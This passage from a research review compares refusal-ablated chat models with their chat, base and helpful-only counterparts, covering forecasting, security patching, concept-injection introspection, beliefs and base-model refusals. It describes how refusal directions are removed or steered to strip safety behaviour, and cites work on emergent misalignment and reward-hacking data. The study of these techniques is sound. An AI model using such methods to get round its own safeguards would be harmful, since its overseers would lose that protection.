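Fafuła gives two arguments against explaining the optimism as disinhibition, the idea that refusal was suppressing a favourable opinion in the chat model until ablation removed it. The unmodified models never refused the task, so refusal was not suppressing anything. Disinhibition should also make every ablated model more confident, but Gemma became less confident.

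The first argument rules out refusal as the restraint, but not caution. Post-training could teach a model to temper its forecasts without declining to make them, and the refusal direction might carry some of that caution. The second argument relies on a small change in Gemma's average. The share of Gemma's calls with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, which is clearer evidence, though Fafuła picked that threshold after seeing the data. The results do not fit well with the idea that ablation makes every model bolder, but it could still reduce caution in ways that differ between models.

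Worse instruction-following does not explain the shift. All four models always produced output in the required structured format. On Fafuła's other checks, the two Qwen models scored the same, and the ablated Gemma model was slightly less specific about what would change its answer. Keeping to a format through thousands of calls is also expected of a chat model, although some recent base models can produce structured output too.

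Small technical differences can easily produce false effects in studies like this. In a pilot, Fafuła compared models compressed by different methods, and ablation seemed to remove doubt. That result did not hold up with uncompressed models. In the main study, the ablated Gemma model came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it with the correct template.

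Both ablated models came from one maker, whose exact procedure is not fully public, and the study used one task, one role and one language, Polish. Fafuła accepts that the optimism could be part of a more general agreeableness, which would link it to the TruthfulQA drop. The study had no control model with an unrelated direction removed, so it is unclear whether the shift comes from removing the refusal direction or would follow from any edit of similar size.

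### Defensive security tasks

Software security is a different kind of test, because legitimate work on vulnerabilities uses much of the same vocabulary as an attack. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 chat models with publicly released ablated versions. The models had to decide whether code was vulnerable, name the type of weakness and identify the vulnerable lines. The Gemma pair also had to write patches. Each task came in three wordings: a neutral code review, a review that the prompt described as authorised, and a review phrased in professional security terms.

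On the first three tasks, both kinds of model nearly always gave a usable answer, so refusal had little direct influence. The ablated models were somewhat better at finding vulnerable lines. The ablated Gemma model's first choice was correct in 10.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the Gemma chat model. For Qwen, the figures were 7.0% and 4.1%. The chat models did better on some of the broader questions. With neutral wording, the Gemma chat model named the right type of weakness in 23% of cases, compared with 18% for the ablated model.

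The gap was much larger for patches. Li and colleagues gave the Gemma models 59 real vulnerabilities in Java programs, each in all three wordings, and tracked every patch through a series of checks. The table shows how many patches passed each check, with the two security-related wordings combined.

| Check | Neutral wording, 59 tasks: chat model | Neutral wording, 59 tasks: ablated model | Security wording, 118 tasks: chat model | Security wording, 118 tasks: ablated model |
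|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply contains a usable patch | 32 | 40 | 21 | 80 |
| Patch applies to the code | 29 | 38 | 15 | 77 |
| Program compiles | 11 | 19 | 5 | 39 |
| Patch blocks the known attack | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Program passes all tests | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The chat model produced a usable patch for more than half of the tasks when the prompt used neutral language, but for fewer than a fifth when it mentioned authorisation or used security terms. The ablated model produced one for about two-thirds of the tasks in either case. This is roughly what the same-assistant hypothesis predicts. If security vocabulary triggers refusals or low-effort replies, then removing the refusal direction should remove the vocabulary's effect without changing the rest of the model's work.

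The results were less consistent with neutral prompts. Even in ordinary code-review language, the ablated Qwen model's first choice of vulnerable line was correct in 10.0% of cases, compared with 6.6% for its chat model. But with neutral wording, the Gemma chat model did better than its ablated version on Python and C or C++ programs. In C and C++, the chat model wrote usable patches for 62 of 65 vulnerabilities and fully repaired seven, while the ablated model wrote usable patches for 54 and fully repaired four. Full repairs were so rare in every language that chance could easily have reversed the final counts, but the gap in usable patches is stronger evidence of a difference. Ablation seems to have changed how these models handled code even when the wording was unlikely to trigger a refusal.

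Another possible cause is a difference in how the models were compressed. Li and colleagues tested compressed copies of the models as their publishers had released them, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of removing refusal. Fafuła's pilot showed that mismatched compression can produce a convincing but false difference between a chat model and its ablated version.

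### Helpful-only models and unprompted harm

None of the studies above compared an ablated model with a helpful-only model built from the same base, which could help to explain these changes. If the helpful-only model shared the ablated model's optimism or lower TruthfulQA score, a lack of refusals might be enough to cause that change; otherwise, the edit itself would be the more likely cause.

The closest comparison comes from Arditi and colleagues, who fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B chat model to comply with harmful requests and compared it with the ablated version. Both models almost entirely stopped refusing. On the original chat model's own replies to harmless requests, the loss was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 for the ablated model and 0.273 for the fine-tuned model. Ablation therefore left the model closer to the original than fine-tuning did. But the fine-tuned model had learned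 to refuse before it learned to comply, so it is not a substitute for a model that never had refusal training.

Helpful-only training can also have side effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied how training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Before any such training, a helpful-only version of GPT-4o scored 7% on the paper's measure of misalignment. The problems were limited to a few narrow areas, and the paper attributes them to the helpful-only training. Further training on harmless data written by people, or on examples of gaming a task's scoring, raised the score to as much as three times its original level. So even if an ablated model resembled a helpful-only one, that would not prove that ablation had removed only refusal.

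The evidence so far shows that ablated models comply with more requests, but not how often, if ever, they volunteer harm that nobody asked for. Tests with harmful requests cannot answer this question, because the user has already asked for the harm. An experimenter would have to give the ablated model many harmless requests and count the replies that contain dangerous advice, hostility or deception. Arditi and colleagues' sample of harmless requests comes closest to this test, and the examples they print contain none of these. The sample was too small, however, to rule out unprompted harm in a few per cent of replies, which is how often it occurred with the helpful-only GPT-4o. Fafuła's study and the security tasks measured other things.

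### Whether the changes run toward the base model

A study that doesn't test the pretrained base model cannot show whether ablation moves a chat model toward it or away from it. Suppose a chat model predicts in 50% of cases that a stock will rise, and its ablated version does so in 62%. That 12-point increase is a move toward the base model if the base model would predict a rise in 80% of cases, but a move away from it if the base model would do so in 30%. This limit applies to the TruthfulQA scores, Fafuła's results and the security tasks.

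Reversion could still explain some of these changes. It could explain Fafuła's confidence results only if the base version of Gemma is less confident than its chat version, and the base version of Qwen is more confident than its chat version. An experimenter could check this by giving the base models the same briefs. However, many base models would need example answers in the prompt before they produced a usable call, and those examples could affect how optimistic or confident the model is. The chat and ablated models would then need the same examples. The study of introspection is one of the few to have tested base, chat and ablated models on the same task.

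## Experiments that test base, chat and ablated models side by side

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) provides the most thorough comparison of base, chat and ablated models. It tests all three versions of Gemma 3 27B and compares their answers and the circuit that produces them.

### Detecting an injected concept

The task comes from Lindsey. The experimenters first compute a vector for a concept, such as bread. They record the model's activation at one layer after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They then explain to the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. Finally, they ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. On injection trials they add the concept vector v to the activation x at layer 37 of 62:

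x' = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection, and control trials have no injection. Another language model reads each answer and judges whether it coherently claims to have noticed an injected thought. The detection rate is the share of injection trials with such a claim, and the false-alarm rate is the share of control trials with one. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on both, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

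| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injection strength | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 to 4 | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Chat model | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Ablated model | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model claimed to notice a thought about as often without an injection as with one, so its answers gave no information about whether an injection had taken place. The chat model missed most injections but raised no false alarms. The ablated model detected almost six times as many injections as the chat model but raised some false alarms. It both detected the injection and named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, compared with 4.6% for the chat model.

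If ablation had turned the chat model back into the base model, both of its rates should have been near 40%. One can express a partial move as a share of the gap between the two:

share = (ablated − chat) / (base − chat)

A share of 0 means that ablation changed nothing, and a share of 1 means full reversion to the base model's rate. The share is about 0.17 (7.3 / 42.3) for false alarms and about 1.8 for detections, where the ablated model went well past the base model's rate, so a single degree of reversion could not produce both figures.

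The base model got the dialogue as plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", while the chat and ablated models got it in Gemma's chat template. To measure the effect of the format, the researchers also gave the chat model the plain-text dialogue. It detected fewer injections but still raised no false alarms, so the format alone does not explain the base model's 42.3% false-alarm rate.

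The role a model plays seems to matter. When the researchers recast the dialogue as a conversation between two named characters, or as a scene in a story, the chat model also began to report injected thoughts when there were none. The base model may have treated the whole transcript as a story of this kind, in which the AI is likely to notice something.

### The circuit behind the answers

Each layer of the network contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. On injection trials, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP at a time in the chat model with that MLP's average output on trials without an injection. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output had the largest effect, cutting the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2% at strength 4. When they instead copied a component's output from an injection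 trial into a trial without one, only the layer-45 MLP significantly raised detection.

The ablated model showed the same pattern, and the same layer stood out in both tests. In the base model, no single component had a meaningful effect.

The researchers studied the MLPs with transcoders, which split an MLP's activity into many separate features. They found a group of "gate" features, mostly from layer 45 onwards, that promote the answer "No". The most important one responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no". The gates are active by default, so the model answers "no" unless an injection suppresses them enough. Hundreds of thousands of weaker features in earlier layers each respond to certain injections and together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the top 200 or so gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

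A gate's activity, plotted against injection strength, forms an upside-down V. It peaks when there is no injection and falls whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector. For the three gates they compared, this curve was prominent in the chat and ablated models and much weaker or absent in the base model.

This evidence is more informative about the ablated model than about the base model. The researchers applied transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained on the chat model to all three versions, so they could have missed a base-model circuit made of different features. Replacing MLP outputs does not depend on transcoders, but the base model's answers did not depend on the injection, so there was no detection to remove. In the ablated model, the same component has the same function as before ablation. However, some of the earlier features tracked detection less closely after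 ablation, and the researchers suggest that the ablated model may use additional evidence.

### When the ability appears during training

The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B publish a checkpoint from each stage of training, so researchers could test when the ability to detect injections appears. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model both raised many false alarms. Only after preference training with DPO did false alarms fall to nearly zero, and only then did the model detect injections more often than it raised false alarms.

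The researchers then did their own short training runs on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Most of these runs started from the fine-tuned checkpoint.

| OLMo 3.1 32B model, at strength 4 | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Published checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Published checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |
| New run: DPO | +14.4 |
| New run: DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
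| New run: DPO with "preferred" and "rejected" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| New run: imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| New run: DPO with the two labels swapped | −21.8 |

The model had to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, not just see good ones. The subject of the answers mattered much less. DPO without any safety data still added 11.5 points, while DPO on safety data alone added only 3.8, with an uncertainty of 2.7.

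These results make the task a good test of the reversion hypothesis, which predicts that removing refusal will also remove abilities that post-training built for other purposes. Telling injection trials from control trials is one such ability, since OLMo can learn it without safety data. Gemma, at least, can still do it after ablation.

The origin of the ability in Gemma is less clear. Applying DPO to Gemma's base model produced a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the official chat model, so other parts of Google's training must account for most of the difference.

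### What ablation changed

The results also count against a strict version of the same-assistant hypothesis, because the ablated model answered a harmless question very differently from the chat model. The researchers suggest that refusal training also teaches a model to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that ablation weakens that tendency.

To test that explanation without ablation, they trained five chat models to prefer certain kinds of answer. When the preferred answers affirmed that the model has some counterpart to human inner states, all five became better at distinguishing injections from controls, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training on an emotional style of writing raised false alarms, and training on tentative language had no effect. Denying such inner states therefore seems to suppress detection. If so, ablation removed a habit closely related to refusal and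 left the detection circuit in place.

The chat and ablated models may be equally sensitive to injections and differ only in how much evidence they need before they answer "yes". If the evidence varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and an injection shifts the whole curve upwards, then the ablated model's detection and false-alarm rates imply a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. A chat model with the same shift, and a threshold strict enough to detect only 10.8% of injections, would raise a false alarm on about one control trial in a thousand, which an experiment could easily record as zero.

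The improvement depends on which direction is removed. The researchers repeated the ablation on Gemma and four other chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and compared it with removing a random direction to the same degree. At the best setting for each model, refusal ablation increased the difference between detections and false alarms by 14.6 points in OLMo and 58.2 in Gemma, with the other three models in between. Removing a random direction rarely increased it. At strength 2, however, the average gain in OLMo was negligible, so Gemma's large gain is not typical.

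The ablated Gemma model's false alarms are what one might expect from an assistant with little refusal training, though they could also look like a small step towards the base model. In Lindsey's tests of Claude models on the same task, no public version raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, but some of the helpful-only variants did so at high rates. The helpful-only variants of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus still detected injections significantly more often than they raised false alarms, which none of the pretrained base models Lindsey tested did. With 63.8% detections and 7.3% false alarms, the ablated Gemma model resembles these three helpful-only models more than it resembles a base model.

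Strong injections made the ablated model's text incoherent, so the researchers focused on strength 2. The unmodified chat model did best at strength 4, where it detected about 38% of injections without false alarms. Compared with that result, ablation raised detection by about 26 points instead of 53. Lindsey saw the same breakdown in unablated Claude models at high strengths, so the incoherence is not itself a sign of reversion.

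Incoherence could also lower the base model's score, because the judge counted every incoherent answer as a failure to detect. If injections garbled some of the model's answers, its detection rate would understate how often its readable answers were "yes", which could hide a slight sensitivity to injections.

The edit also differed from the standard one that Arditi and colleagues studied, because it removed a separate direction at each layer and varied in strength across layers. The standard edit could affect the circuit differently.

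### The dispute over the task

Researchers disagree about whether this task measures introspection. One objection is that an injection may push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that this bias entirely explained the apparent success in its yes-or-no tests, since injections shifted the answers to all such questions alike. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the usual question with a control question, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", in Llama 3.1 8B. Across layers and injection strengths, the balance between "yes" and "no" moved almost identically for both questions, with a correlation of 0.999. The paper rules out a bias because the average balance on the control question was close to zero, but a bias that affected both questions would produce such a correlation.

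Other models gave different results. When Lindsey injected concepts into Claude Opus 4.1 while asking it unrelated questions whose answer was "no", the model did not answer "yes" more often. In Gemma, the researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and computed the difference between their vectors. For 23.3% of pairs, the model reported a thought both when they added this difference and when they subtracted it. A single direction that promotes "yes" could explain only one of these two reports.

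Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a subtler bias in Qwen3 235B. At many layers, an injection made the model just as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one layer where this did not happen, the model still claimed in 29% of coherent answers to feel as though it had hands. These rates were lower than its rate of detecting injections at the same layer, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real. However, the model often could not identify what it had detected, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple".

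A second objection is that models detect something but are not observing their own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported an injection on these trials too. They also failed to separate the two cases when the experimenters offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be noticing that something is unusual, regardless of its source. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an internal change can still count as introspection if the report depends on the change, arises inside the model and is not just a direct translation of the change into words.

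The argument against reversion to the base model requires only a behaviour that post-training created and that survives ablation. It holds whether that behaviour is introspection or just the detection of unusual states.

A bias towards "yes" would matter more. If injections make every model more likely to answer "yes", ablation might simply have strengthened that effect, which would fit the greater agreeableness that the TruthfulQA results suggested. Ablation would then not have improved detection in any useful sense. The comparison with the base model would still hold, because it rests mainly on the control trials, which have no injection to cause a bias. Post-training taught Gemma to answer "no" by default, and after ablation it still did so on nearly 93% of control trials, compared with about 58% for the base model.

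### Beliefs, opinions and variety of output

The introspection task is too narrow to support conclusions about a whole model, and few other experiments test all three versions. The closest study on beliefs is *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), which used questionnaires to test three chat models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B) before and after ablation. One questionnaire asked to what extent various things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10, and 500 US residents had answered most of the same questions.

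| Things rated | Chat models | Ablated models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |

Ratings of humans and scores on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states did not change significantly. Belief in the supernatural rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. On 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the ablated models' answers were closer to the public's.

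Kim and colleagues interpret these changes as the return of attitudes that safety training had suppressed, and treat the ablated model as a simulation of one without safety training. The table only partly supports this. Ablation moved the ratings of animals closer to the human average, but the chat models' ratings for the other three categories were already within 0.2 points of that average, and ablation moved them nearly two points away.

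The experiment also cannot show that ablation restored anything, because nobody gave the questionnaires to a base model. Kim and colleagues examined only the activations of the base version of Llama 3 8B, not its answers. The direction for attributing minds to things was at 100 degrees to the safety direction in the base model and at 110 degrees in the chat model. Post-training may therefore have linked claims about minds to unsafe answers, but these angles don't show how the base model would rate a chatbot's mind.

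The size of some effects is also uncertain. On a six-point question about belief in God, the ablated models scored 0.23 points higher than the chat models, but an earlier version of the study, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), reported an increase of 2.94 points.

Other studies compare base and chat models but don't include an ablated one. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) compared how favourably three pairs of base and chat models wrote about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On neutral questions, the gap in favour of Biden was 0.127 for the base models and 0.184 for the chat models. On questions about the drawbacks of the candidates' policies, it was 0.012 for the base models and 0.117 for the chat models.

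The variety of a model's answers also changes during post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much the wording varied when a model summarised the same news article several times. On one set of articles, the score fell from 1.09 for the base model to 0.99 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.77 after preference training and 0.72 in the finished chat model. If ablation made a chat model behave like its base model again, the ablated model should recover much of this variety. Adding one ablated model to the experiment would test this.

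No published study appears to compare the base, chat and ablated versions of a model under matched conditions on personality, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), moral judgement or answers to harmful requests.

### What a matched comparison needs

The hardest part of designing these experiments is finding a fair prompt for the base model. Arditi and colleagues gave base models the instruction alone to compare activations, but this is a poor way to compare behaviour because a base model may not answer at all. A better prompt would give all three models the same few sample exchanges on unrelated subjects.

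The chat and ablated models should also receive the task in two formats, plain text and the chat template. *Mind the Gap* (2025) did this for story writing, giving base models a text to complete and chat models both that text and a conversational request. The chat models' stories were less varied than the base models' even with the same completion prompt, and the chat template usually reduced variety further. Adding an ablated model to this design would separate the effect of ablation from the effect of the format.

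Failure on one prompt does not establish that a model lacks an ability. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. With a short question, the probability that the model reported the injection was 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model could detect an injection, this rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document made detection less accurate. A base model that fails with one prompt might succeed with another, so experimenters should try several prompts on each model and report all the results.

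A judge that records incoherent or off-topic text as "no" will mistake a base model's poor formatting for its opinion or ability. Experimenters can count such replies separately, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers before it writes anything. Kim and colleagues used the second method for their survey questions, and it would work equally well for a base model.

The three models should differ only in training and ablation, so they need the same numerical precision, and the chat and ablated models need the same template. After an outdated template spoiled one run, Fafuła checked that both models received exactly the same tokens. Fafuła also gave the models six sensitive requests to confirm that they were labeled correctly. The chat models refused nearly all of them, and the ablated models refused at most 17%.

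The experiment should also include, as controls, a chat model with a random direction removed and a helpful-only model trained from the same base. OLMo suits this experiment because its developers publish its intermediate checkpoints and preference data. Researchers could train their own helpful-only version without the safety examples and compare it with the ablated model on tasks where the base and chat models clearly differ.

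## Refusals by base models, and steering them with a chat model's direction

Whether ablation returns a chat model to its base state depends partly on how the base model treats harmful requests. An ablated model that complies with everything matches the base model in this respect only if the base model never refuses; otherwise, the ablated model is more compliant. Experiments since 2024 have found that many base models do refuse, and that a refusal direction taken from a chat model can make some of them refuse more or stop refusing.

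### The chat model's direction in base-model activations

Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in four base models. They ran each base model and its chat version on 128 harmful and harmless requests and recorded the activations at the last token. They then measured the cosine similarity between these activations and the direction they had extracted from the chat model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

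In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The base models received only the request and a line break, so nothing in the prompt suggested that an assistant would reply. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction exists before chat training and that safety training reuses it for refusal.

The measurement shows that a base model separates harmful from harmless requests along this direction, but not that it uses the direction to refuse, because the experimenters observed the activations without changing them. Predicting text about crimes and weapons requires a model to recognise those subjects anyway, since they affect which words come next. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar signal in four Qwen3 base models, where neurons linked to refusal already respond differently to harmful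 and harmless prompts.

In the same appendix, Arditi and colleagues state that base models do not refuse harmful requests, since these models only predict text. The appendix does not test this claim.

### How often base models refuse

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two pairs of base and chat models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was harmful. Base Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, compared with 0% for its chat version. Base Gemma 7B gave harmful replies to 85.4%, compared with 2.1% for its chat version. Some of the base models' harmless replies were refusals, but a base model can also give a harmless reply by changing the subject or repeating the question.

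In September 2024, researchers counted refusals in an informal experiment on three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They compared each with a chat model built from it (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1). Every model received the 100 harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues had used in their main test. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase.

On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals depended on the prompt. Many of the refusals from base Qwen and base Gemma read much like a chat model's.

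These counts are approximate. Phrase-matching misses refusals that use unusual words, which is a particular risk with base models because their wording varies more. The experimenters read replies as a check and advise against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes.

The prompts also differed between models. Base Qwen handled its chat version's template well. Base Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's template, so the experimenters changed it slightly, for example by labelling the reply "assistant" instead of "model". Base LLaMA 1 received plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels. The experimenters left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, to avoid telling the base model how to behave. All three formats still marked the next turn as an assistant's,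 so the 48% applies to base models continuing an assistant's part in a dialogue.

### Adding and removing the direction in base models

The experimenters extracted one refusal direction from the base model and one from the chat model in each pair, and tested both in the base model.

| Change to the base model | Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA 1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refusals often resemble a chat model's | Refuses about half of harmful requests, in short and blunt replies |
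| Add the chat model's direction | Refuses over 88% of harmful requests, and many harmless ones | Refuses more harmful and harmless requests |
| Add the base model's own direction | Much the same, in slightly different words | Refuses more, often claiming incapacity |
| Ablate either direction | Refusals nearly disappear | No significant change |

In the Qwen and Gemma base models, adding the chat model's direction produced refusals, and ablating it reduced the models' own refusals. The ablation result is good evidence that these base models use the direction, since adding it can show only that it is enough to produce refusals. Together, the results suggest that post-training in these two families strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

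The experimenters report no control with a random direction, though one would have been useful because base models' replies are easy to disturb. However, a random edit would be unlikely to remove nearly all refusals, and even less likely to make a model refuse harmless requests.

Base models are easy to get to refuse, so the results from adding the direction are less impressive than they look. When Qi and colleagues began the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell to 2.1% for base Llama 2 and 1.0% for base Gemma. A base model can learn from ordinary writing that a text that begins by refusing normally goes on refusing.

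Steering therefore only has to change the opening words. A direction could do this by making "I cannot" more probable, without affecting any judgement about harm. Post-training may work the same way. Qi and colleagues compared base and chat models token by token on harmful answers and found that the models' predictions differed most in the first few tokens.

The Assistant Axis, the direction associated with a chat model's role as an assistant, also transfers to base models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes extracting it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the base versions while they completed statements about their own purpose and traits. The base models then tended to write as helpful people and mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often. The paper concludes that the axis comes mainly from helpful and harmless human characters the base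 model had already learned, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. The refusal direction could have a similar origin if chat training attached a human habit of declining requests to an AI character.

All of these experiments test transfer from chat to base. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also tests the reverse, which is a separate question.

### LLaMA 1 and refusals that claim incapacity

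LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests, although it is very unlikely to have seen any of ChatGPT's refusals in its training data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and LLaMA's developers collected all the web pages before that month. Other sources, such as books and code, make up less than a tenth of the data.

Base LLaMA 1 refused more briefly than the chat model Vicuna, which explained at length why a request was wrong. When the experimenters added LLaMA 1's own refusal direction, the base model often replied that it did not understand the request or did not know how to carry it out. They call such replies "incompetent refusals".

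When a model replies that it doesn't know the answer, it gives no sign of having recognised any harm. But harm, or something that accompanies it, still seems to make such replies more likely. The three base models refused an average of 3% of harmless requests, so LLaMA 1 can have refused at most about 10% of them, compared with about half of the harmful ones. The harmful requests may also have been harder or more unusual, which would give the model another reason to predict an "I don't know" reply.

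LLaMA 1 kept refusing whichever direction the experimenters ablated. Its refusals may not depend on any single direction, or the experimenters may have failed to extract the right one. If LLaMA 1 declines because a task seems too difficult, comparing harmful with harmless requests might miss the cause, but comparing tasks it treats as possible with tasks it treats as impossible might find it.

Adding the chat model's direction could make LLaMA 1 refuse, even though its own refusals did not depend on that direction. Steering a base model this way is therefore not enough to show that it refuses in the same way as the chat model. LLaMA 1 is also weaker than Gemma 2 9B and sometimes only repeats the request, so its different behaviour may have causes other than the lack of chatbot text in its training data.

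### The objection about training data

Critics questioned whether Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are base models in the usual sense. The developers of Qwen2, the next version, report that they used earlier Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, and also added instruction data. Qwen 1.5 may have had similar training, but the details are not public. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. One critic argued that such filtering explained the refusals better than stray ChatGPT transcripts did.

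Filtering training data can make a model refuse more often without adding any refusals to the data. Suppose a corpus contains 100 harmful requests, and 60 of the replies comply, 20 refuse and 20 do something else. A filter that deletes 90% of the compliant replies leaves only 6 of them, so refusals rise from 20% to 43% of the remaining replies. A model that predicts the filtered corpus accurately will refuse about twice as often.

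The critic later withdrew this explanation because of the LLaMA 1 results, but still thought that filtering and ChatGPT transcripts could explain much of why newer base models follow instructions better and refuse more eloquently. This weaker claim fits the evidence well. Ordinary text seems to be enough to teach a model to refuse, but the polished style of Qwen's and Gemma's refusals probably comes from something else.

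Another critic suggested testing Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. One of the experimenters gave harmful requests to Pythia 12B with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. The model often wrote nonsense, but it refused 13% of the requests. With Vicuna's system prompt, it refused all of them, often by claiming it was unable to comply.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) found no instance of "as an AI language model" in 383 billion tokens of The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. Pythia's refusals are therefore unlikely to be copies of ChatGPT's. This is the strongest argument against the idea that base models refuse only because chatbot output has leaked into their training data.

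A single refusal rate reveals little about a base model. Vicuna's system prompt, which is two sentences long and does not mention harm or refusal, raised Pythia's rate from 13% to 100%. That 87-point increase is about twice the average gap between the base and chat models in the original experiment. The experimenter did not report how often Pythia refused harmless requests with the same prompt, so it may have been refusing almost everything.

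Newer web text contains more chatbot language, but still very little. Šekrst found "as an AI language model" 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a corpus that includes some assistant transcripts. The phrase appeared about 2,664 times per billion tokens in a set of fine-tuning dialogues for OLMo 2. Only 0.8% of replies to direct questions about its inner life were in the voice of an AI for the base version of OLMo 2 1B, whose pretraining data resembles Dolma. Of all the passages it produced in that voice, 74% were continuations of a story about a chatbot.

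If other web corpora resemble Dolma, stray transcripts are probably too rare to make a base model write like a chatbot by default. Instruction data or synthetic text that developers add on purpose is a more likely cause. Developers can also add refusals this way. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines.

### Why a text predictor might refuse

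A base model can refuse a request without having any aversion to harm. The label "Assistant" suggests someone whose job is to help, and people in such jobs often refuse to help with a crime. If the label were "Henchman", the most likely reply would probably be more cooperative.

One can write the chance of a refusal as a sum over the characters who might be speaking:

P(refusal) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(refusal | character, request)

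Suppose the model gives a 30% probability that the speaker is a conscientious assistant, who would refuse nine times in ten, and a 70% probability that it is someone else, who would refuse one time in ten. The chance of a refusal is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. If a system prompt raises the probability of the conscientious assistant to 95%, the chance of a refusal rises to 86%, even though each character refuses as often as before. This could explain Pythia's reaction to Vicuna's system prompt.

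Post-training could raise the refusal rate in the same way, by making the conscientious assistant the default character. This fits the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. As *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out, that theory implies that a base model already contains all the ingredients of the assistant.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) recounts another experiment by Marks and colleagues, which suggests that a base model has no general preference for harmless text. A user says that a coin flip will decide whether they ask for a harmless or a harmful task, and the text stops just before the result. The pretrained base of Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the coin as fair, while the post-trained model gave more probability to the result that led to the harmless task. A base model that generally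 avoided harmful subjects should have favoured that result too. The base model's refusals are more likely to depend on which character it is predicting.

The same reasoning can explain why base models claim incapacity. One of the experimenters guessed that people online very often apologise that they can't help because they don't know how. Šekrst's counts are consistent with this. The Pile contains "I don't have time" 226 times per billion tokens and "I don't have access" 72 times, but "as an AI, I" only 0.02 times. These phrases come from all kinds of writing and need not be replies to harmful requests, but the counts suggest that a base model's training data contains far more statements from people who cannot do something than from chatbots that decline on principle.

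### Measurements on newer base models

Refusal rates in newer base models range from very low to almost as high as a chat model's. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three pairs of models.

| Model | Base model's refusal rate | Chat model's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
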